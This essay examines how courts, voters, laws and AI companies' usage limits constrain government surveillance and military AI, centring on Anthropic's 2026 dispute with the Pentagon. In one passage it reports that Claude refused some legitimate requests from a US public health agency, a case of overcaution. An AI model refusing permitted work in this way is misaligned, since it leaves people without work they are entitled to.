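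Israel extended a security tool to public health and later restricted its use. In March 2020 the government let Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace people infected with the coronavirus through a secret phone database meant for counterterrorism. The Supreme Court ruled in April that this required legislation. Parliament passed a law, and in March 2021 the court restricted the tracking mainly to people who refused to cooperate with contact tracers. Israelis had challenged the tracking in public and in court within weeks, whereas Palestinians in the West Bank have had little success in limiting the same service's surveillance of them because they cannot vote in Israeli elections.

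### Did courts and the press make the difference?

Human Rights Watch observes that surveillance can erode democracy too, but that privacy laws, independent courts, free media and civil society help to expose and check it. The cases above mostly agree, although courts did less than one might expect:

| System | How people learned of the problem | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | The city's own tests | City officials |
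| Surveillance plane, Baltimore | A magazine report | City officials, then a court |
| Flock cameras, many US towns | Public records, residents, journalists | Mostly town councils |
| Virus tracking, Israel | The government announced it | Supreme Court and parliament |
| Medicaid data for ICE | Journalists and state governments | A court, in part |

Amsterdam is the best example of a government choosing to drop such a system. SlimmeCheck scored welfare applications for signs of fraud, and early tests wrongly flagged people from outside the Netherlands more often than Dutch citizens. Developers adjusted the model, but when the city tried it on real applications in 2023, the new version was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Sania and colleagues report that when officials dropped the system, they also cited results showing that it did worse than the existing method. They recommend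 that governments set performance standards before a trial begins, partly because officials can then abandon a system that fails without embarrassment. No court or newspaper forced Amsterdam to stop, but the city was probably more careful because of a recent national scandal in which tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud.

The American cases suggest that these checks work better against a town's police than against a federal agency. Journalists exposed both Flock and Mobile Fortify. A town council could end its use of Flock at its next meeting, in front of the people who had complained. Only people in Washington could take Mobile Fortify away from ICE, which has a much larger budget and the president's support.

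An autocracy can also pull back from a new use of surveillance. In June 2022, depositors who had lost access to their savings travelled to Zhengzhou, in central China, to protest against several rural banks. Many found that their pandemic health codes, which decided who could enter a station or a shop, had turned red although they were not infected. Officials had used the codes to restrict the movement of more than 1,300 people. After anger on Chinese social media and criticism even in some state newspapers, the authorities punished five local officials. But the depositors could not end the health codes through elections or the courts, and the codes stayed in use until December, when the government gave up its pandemic policy for other reasons.

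## Do AI companies' limits on government use hold?

A few private companies build the most capable AI models, and several have promised not to let governments use them for certain kinds of coercion. The people who make these promises are unelected and can withdraw them. Between 2018 and 2025, companies gave up most of their broad promises without any government ordering them to. In 2026 the Pentagon directly pressured Anthropic over two narrower limits. The company kept both and lost the Pentagon's business.

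### Promises made and withdrawn

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop supplying image recognition to Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pledged that Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

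Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Governments use the same rivalry argument. The pledge had kept Google out of Maven but had not slowed the project much, because other companies took over the work.

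OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the weapons company Anduril on defence against drones. Meta also prohibited military use of its Llama models, but made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024.

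In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Journalists later sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated exercises. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products, which Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called a conflict of interest.

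Some limits have lasted longer. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon imposed a one-year ban on American police using its face recognition software, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. Police could still buy similar software from Clearview and other companies. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft employees had protested for months, and the company had fired several of them. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

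| Company | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance (2018) | Dropped in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | No military use | Dropped in January 2024 |
| Meta | No military use of Llama | Exception for American agencies in November 2024 |
| Amazon | No face recognition for American police (2020) | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians | Enforced against an Israeli unit in 2025 |
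| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Kept in 2026, at the cost of Pentagon work |

The limits in the table that lasted were mostly narrow. A company that bans a single product or practice can still sell everything else, while one that bans all military use gives up a whole market. But six cases are too few to establish a rule, and Google's pledge didn't last even though it was fairly narrow.

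### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, which was mostly undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

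Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running on military systems, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that the law had not caught up. He objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be very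 grave. Better models would therefore weaken his objection to autonomous warfare but not his objection to surveillance, which would last until the law changed.

The two limits did not cover most coercive uses of AI. Claude could help choose targets if people decided whether to strike, and the surveillance rule did not protect foreigners. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

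### The ultimatum

Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He described Claude's capabilities as "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns as "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

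Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. No American company had received the label before, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

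Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memo, on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That is at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, so a company considering a similar refusal would have to take into account much more than the loss of the contract.

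### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. Lin, in California, heard the challenge to the label under section 3252, a law about sabotage of sensitive military systems. She also heard the challenges to Trump's order and to Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

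Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. The Pentagon had worked with the company for two years under the same restrictions, given it a high security clearance and praised its product. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving the company any warning or chance to reply.

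Lin also thought the label did not fit the law. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order the wider boycott.

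Judge Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she said it was free to choose another supplier. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) points out that she also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Her ruling would probably do little to stop a government from quietly letting a contract lapse over such limits.

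The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the supply of military AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

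*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the majority's reasons. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It held that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to weigh the risks.

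Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she thought it did, but this must be a mistake for "did not", since she was disagreeing with a ruling for the government.

The two courts weighed some of the same evidence differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly before Lin. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice. The majority in Washington treated such refusals as a reason for concern whatever their motive.

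| | Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Designation and wider boycott struck down | Designation upheld |

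Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws, and neither court has authority over the other. Together they allow the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. But the Pentagon cannot forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, and other agencies cannot cut off the company because of Trump's order. The wording of the two laws also explains part of the difference between the rulings, since a supplier does not have to be hostile to count as a risk under the 2018 act.

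The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitution, because the courts gave opposite accounts of why the government acted. Only a higher court, or the full D.C. Circuit, could resolve that conflict. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was also still pending in October.

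### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says that its signed agreement rules out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits cover both uses Anthropic had refused, yet the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and punished Anthropic.

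The passages OpenAI published from its government contract allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bar them from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract apparently lets weapons act alone wherever current rules do. OpenAI said it had tied the contract to the rules as they stood at signing, so that the government could not loosen the limit by changing them. If so, the contract adds little to existing law but would make some of it harder for the government to avoid. In a leaked internal memo, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though as head of its competitor Anthropic he was not a neutral judge.

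Lin's ruling suggests another explanation: officials objected mainly to Anthropic arguing in public. The two explanations could both be true, because a company that accepts limits based on the department's own rules gives officials less to object to and has less reason to complain to journalists.

Outsiders know less about the terms for Google and xAI. Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts, and xAI reportedly accepted that standard in February. The Intercept found a fully redacted section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract, but no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI. It was still waiting for those two companies' agreements for classified networks, so a similar section may appear in documents the government has not released.

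On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The German broadcaster DW noted that the deals left out Anthropic. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. That requirement is hard to assess because the situations are unnamed. In September the department expected to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's Claude by October.

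### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

Besides forbidding a use by contract, an AI company can train its model to refuse it. The Pentagon has also tried to reduce these refusals. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the contract papers included a version of OpenAI's agreement in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

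OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesman said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that they agreed that day to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but a few hours later told it to disregard the confirmation.

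A mix-up between versions is plausible, but outsiders cannot settle the question without the final text. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The reason may have been innocent, since commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate work, as Claude did at the public health agency, and many legitimate military tasks sound alarming. But a general request for fewer refusals covers both mistaken refusals, such as declining to describe a pathogen, and justified ones, such as declining to help monitor a protest movement.

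### Should governments or companies decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a "veto power" over military operations, and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the case more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

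This argument has force. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an executive who could decide which wars his customers fought would hold a dangerous amount of power. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports the worry. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the call would have been about an exception that loosened the policy.

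Refusing to sell something is different from vetoing its use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it did move. The principle that elected officials decide how to fight gives them a good reason to switch contractors, but not to stop the original contractor's other customers from dealing with it. Accountability to voters also works poorly for secret uses, since voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about.

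Anthropic replies that "all lawful uses" is only as protective as the law, and that legislators wrote much of the law when surveillance took a lot of labour. American agencies have, for example, bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. An agency could use a model to combine such records for millions of people with their public posts and profile each person, and each purchase might still be legal. The government could then move from watching suspects to watching everyone without any legislature approving the change.

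Anthropic's case that the law has a gap is stronger than its case for who should fill it. A company can drop its policy whenever its owners or finances change, as Google did, and its rules protect only the people it chooses to mention. Congress could settle the matter by writing both limits into law, so that "all lawful uses" would exclude what they prohibit. Until then, a contract is a poor substitute for a law, but it may be the only limit in force.

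### When rivals will supply the same thing

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months, so a single refusal did not stop it from using AI. Separate refusals by several companies would also be unlikely to stop the government, because it needs only one willing supplier. Suppose seven companies could supply a system and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing. All seven would refuse only about 21 percent of the time, so the government would find a supplier about 79 percent of the time. Even if each had a 90 percent chance of refusing, the government would find one slightly more than half the time.

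What happens at one company can affect what others decide. Punishing one can frighten the rest, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight people working at AI companies told the court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. A public refusal can also encourage others. In February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their employers to hold the same two limits. OpenAI announced similar limits, though with looser wording, and the executive who led OpenAI's robotics work resigned over the deal.

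Employees had more success in 2018, when Google gave up its Maven contract. The contract was then reportedly worth only about $9 million, so the company lost little money by dropping it. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Employees still have some power because skilled AI researchers are scarce, but they would lose part of it if AI did more of the research.

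Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to spend months moving its classified work, and the resulting lawsuits made internal emails and memos public. Other companies also learned that the courts might protect a supplier that criticises the government, although the ruling in Washington makes that protection much less certain.

A company's refusal hurts the government most when no rival can supply an equivalent. In his February post, Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for finding weaknesses in software, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was soon using Mythos.

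## Do public opinion and law hold these uses back?

An AI company can refuse to supply a government, but only lawmakers can forbid the government to use a technology. In a democracy, those lawmakers answer to voters. Polls have found for more than a decade that many people object to weapons that select their own targets. Lawmakers have written weaker rules than one might expect from those polls, partly because the public's objection covers only a few uses and weakens when people hear a reason for having the weapons.

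### What people think of weapons that choose targets

Public opinion has a minor role in the law of war. Where no specific rule applies, the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, directs states to respect "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch relied on it in 2012 when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter then surveyed 1,000 Americans to test whether people were as shocked as the campaigners believed. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, she reported that 55 percent opposed the weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign against them.

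In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz tested how firm that opposition was by asking some Americans about autonomous weapons without context and describing a situation to others first. Without context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when he described the weapons as protecting American troops or as working better than the alternatives.

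In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to support autonomous weapons but no comparable reasons to oppose them. None of his scenarios had robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. In her own survey, most supporters had wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her survey had already established that people opposed the weapons, and that he wanted to see whether this opposition would survive arguments for them. His aim is reasonable, because a government that wants such weapons will make those arguments. But his sample was not nationally representative, and an experiment with mostly favourable scenarios can't predict how people would react to a disaster.

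Later researchers tested how information about risks affects opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes one such experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

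### Killer robots and everything else

The largest recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from recommending evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people found the autonomous system less appropriate than any other use, including identifying targets for air strikes. But its average score fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

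People who thought AI would benefit society were much more likely to accept its military uses. Each extra point on the scale of benefits went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. The belief that machines should never decide over life and death had almost no connection with overall support for the six uses, although people who held it were clearly less willing to accept the autonomous system. So if someone objects to killer robots, we still know little about their view of software like Maven, which armies use far more.

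The polling company Ipsos collected these answers in January 2026, a month before the bombing of Iran and the strike on the school in Minab. People might also have judged an autonomous weapon more harshly if the question had described one that attacks rather than defends.

Americans seem less permissive when a poll offers them a middle option. Morning Consult (2026) surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Forty-nine percent wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, and 21 percent favoured deploying them. Forty-seven percent thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach, while 29 percent thought it was necessary for national security. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command seven months later, but the poll gives little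 sign that the public wanted more autonomy in weapons.

Support for research without deployment may not last if other countries deploy. *AI on the Battlefield*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers attribute this to concern about security, which makes sense for rivals but less so for allies, whose weapons pose little threat. People may have found the weapons more acceptable because friendly countries were developing them, as the theory that practice makes norms would predict. Learning about foreign development did not affect support for international limits. As in an assurance game, many people may want their country to have the weapons if others do, but prefer a treaty so that nobody does.

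### What Chinese students did not know

China's social credit system is a collection of government blacklists and local scoring schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. It uses less AI than people often assume, but research on it provides some of the best evidence on why people approve of surveillance. For *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao ran an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. They told some students how the authorities could use the system for repression, and others how it helped to maintain social order.

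SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, reports that learning about the system's repressive uses reduced students' support for it by 12 percent. Hearing the social-order argument for the system did not raise support, perhaps because the students already knew it. Of the 650 state media reports the researchers analysed, only about 18 (2.8 percent) portrayed the system negatively in any way.

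A separate survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users found more support among people who had learned about the system from state media, but that could be only because loyal people prefer state media. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose what each student read. However, students are not typical of the country, some may have hidden their doubts, and nobody knows how long the drop in support lasted. URI's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026) describes newer research that also found that opinion depends on media framing, as well as on the kind of behaviour the government monitors.

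Part of the approval in China therefore depends on people not knowing what the system can do to them. This helps explain why a government might censor news of abuses even when protest is unlikely. But good information does not always turn people against surveillance. In November 2021, more than a year after the first widely reported wrongful arrest based on face recognition in the United States, a Pew Research Center survey found that 46 percent of Americans thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, while 27 percent thought it would be bad.

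### Does approval grow with exposure?

To test whether years of military or police use of AI make people more accepting of it, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an army or police force began using it. No published study seems to have done this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 works on attitudes to AI, 29 of them about security. Nearly 60 percent used surveys and about 12 percent used survey experiments. The review's breakdown of methods has no category for repeated interviews with the same people, though a few of the surveys may have included some.

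The closest evidence comes from *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), which reports two surveys that put the same questions to 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. Opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two surveys. With samples of this size, chance alone can easily move a percentage by four points, so the rise is only weak evidence of a trend, and it does not show growing acceptance.

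Surveys that sample different people each time can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people support a weapon in two different years, but in between, 150 people got used to it and began to support it, while 150 others turned against it after a scandal. Two separate samples would show no change, although 300 of the 1,000 people had changed sides.

Familiarity with AI in general may also matter more than familiarity with AI weapons. Horowitz and colleagues point out that ordinary Americans have almost no experience of such weapons. Americans do have experience of chatbots, and Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see benefits in AI accept more of its military uses. If using a chatbot at work makes someone think better of AI, it might also make them more willing to accept AI in war. The 2018 and 2020 surveys cannot test this because they came before ChatGPT, and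 the 2026 survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether using chatbots changed their views.

A good study would also need people who were not exposed. Suppose researchers interview residents of two similar cities before one installs face recognition cameras. Two years later, support has risen from 45 to 55 percent in the city with cameras and from 44 to 51 percent in the other. The cameras would then account for about 3 of the 10 points, and something that affected both cities for the other 7. Towns now installing or removing Flock cameras would be convenient places to try this.

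### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to start drafting rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

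Earlier proposals had been firmer. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two of them:

| Proposal | Time for negotiation | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, early October | 25 days | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, 23 October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Final decision, 21 November | Two years | An instrument of undecided legal status |

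The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Either could block a treaty, because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. Even if each member independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing to a proposal, all 128 would agree only about 28 percent of the time.

Most states wanted more than the conference decided in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, and on 29 October 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN. The conference's Swiss president called the November decision a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that it gave no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

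Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum in Geneva, as the countries that banned landmines did in 1997. They would probably get a stronger text, but without the United States and Russia, whose weapons worry them most. Such a treaty might still affect states that never join, by making buyers, suppliers and allies more cautious. If supporters stay in Geneva, armies will have at least two more years to establish in practice what human control means, the process Bode and Huelss describe.

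### The Pentagon's directive and the Senate's draft

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on autonomous weapons but does not ban them, though people often think it does. It dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive a review in an urgent case.

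The directive is also an internal order, so Hegseth can change it without asking Congress, and President Trump's June order requires an update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence act that would turn much of the directive into law. The text came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the military would have to:

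- let human operators supervise these systems, intervene and shut them down
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- test the systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt
- collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one database.

The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid using AI to help choose nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, although surveillance of Americans was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. The office that would run the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

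By July the text had passed only the committee. It still needed approval from the full Senate, an agreement with the House of Representatives and the president's signature. The same draft would create a command for autonomous systems, and at the end of November Pentagon officials were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not authorise one. This suggests that the act had not yet become law.

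### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about policing. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in a fixed list of serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use an exception, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The act also bars companies from building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did.

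The rules are looser for searches of recorded video. Police who identify people from footage after a demonstration ends do not face the same ban as for live searches, although they still need authorisation in many cases. The difference may not matter much to a protester who fears arrest.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states insisted on this exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to them. If a government uses a military system for ordinary policing, even temporarily, the act applies to that use. But governments have wide freedom to decide what counts as national security, so a government could try to avoid the rules by calling a protest movement a national security threat.

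In March 2025, soon after the EU's AI Act began to apply, Hungary's parliament let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify people who attended, an offence punishable only by a fine. Many lawyers thought this use of face recognition violated the act. More than 100,000 people marched anyway in June, and police later said they would not pursue them. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the act did, as large numbers also protected unveiled women in Tehran.

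### Cities that banned face recognition, and some that changed their minds

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Boston, Portland in Oregon, and more than a dozen other places followed. Most of these bans came before the local police relied much on the technology, so they required few changes to police work.

Some bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia passed a law in 2021 that effectively stopped local police from using it, then replaced it a year later with one that permitted many uses under conditions. Murders had risen sharply across the country in the meantime, and police argued that they needed help to solve them. The bans lasted until there was a strong reason to drop them, as with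 the landmine treaty in the countries that border Russia.

Police also found ways round the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the city's revised rules did not allow them to search for people that way. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report. Such evasions weaken a ban but don't make it useless, because officers who have to ask another force for a search will do so less often than officers who can run one themselves.

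### Does regulation make a weapon normal?

Some critics think rules on how to use a weapon help it spread. A legislature that debates how much supervision an autonomous weapon needs has usually stopped debating whether to have one. Once the rules exist, an army can answer its critics by saying it follows them, and the critics then have to prove a violation. The rules also bring training, budgets and offices whose staff depend on the weapon for their jobs. If so, regulation would produce two of the four signs of normalisation, because objectors would have to justify themselves and the use would be part of the law.

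The Senate draft gives this argument some support. It sets conditions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. An official unsure whether a system allows enough human judgement would learn from the same act that Congress wants more such systems. The historian Samuel Moyn made a broader version of the argument in *Humane* (2021), claiming that efforts to make American wars less cruel had also made them easier to continue.

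Something similar happened in Britain, where Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that this use was unlawful, mainly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The force wrote clearer rules and resumed using the technology in 2022. British police could also see from the judgment what they had to do to use it lawfully, and they now use it more than before.

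Uses also become normal without regulation, which weakens the argument that regulation is the main cause. Automated air defence spread for decades before diplomats discussed autonomous weapons, and Flock's cameras reached thousands of towns while most states had few rules on them. Rules usually arrive late, so they often confirm existing acceptance, and refusing to regulate would not have removed the weapon.

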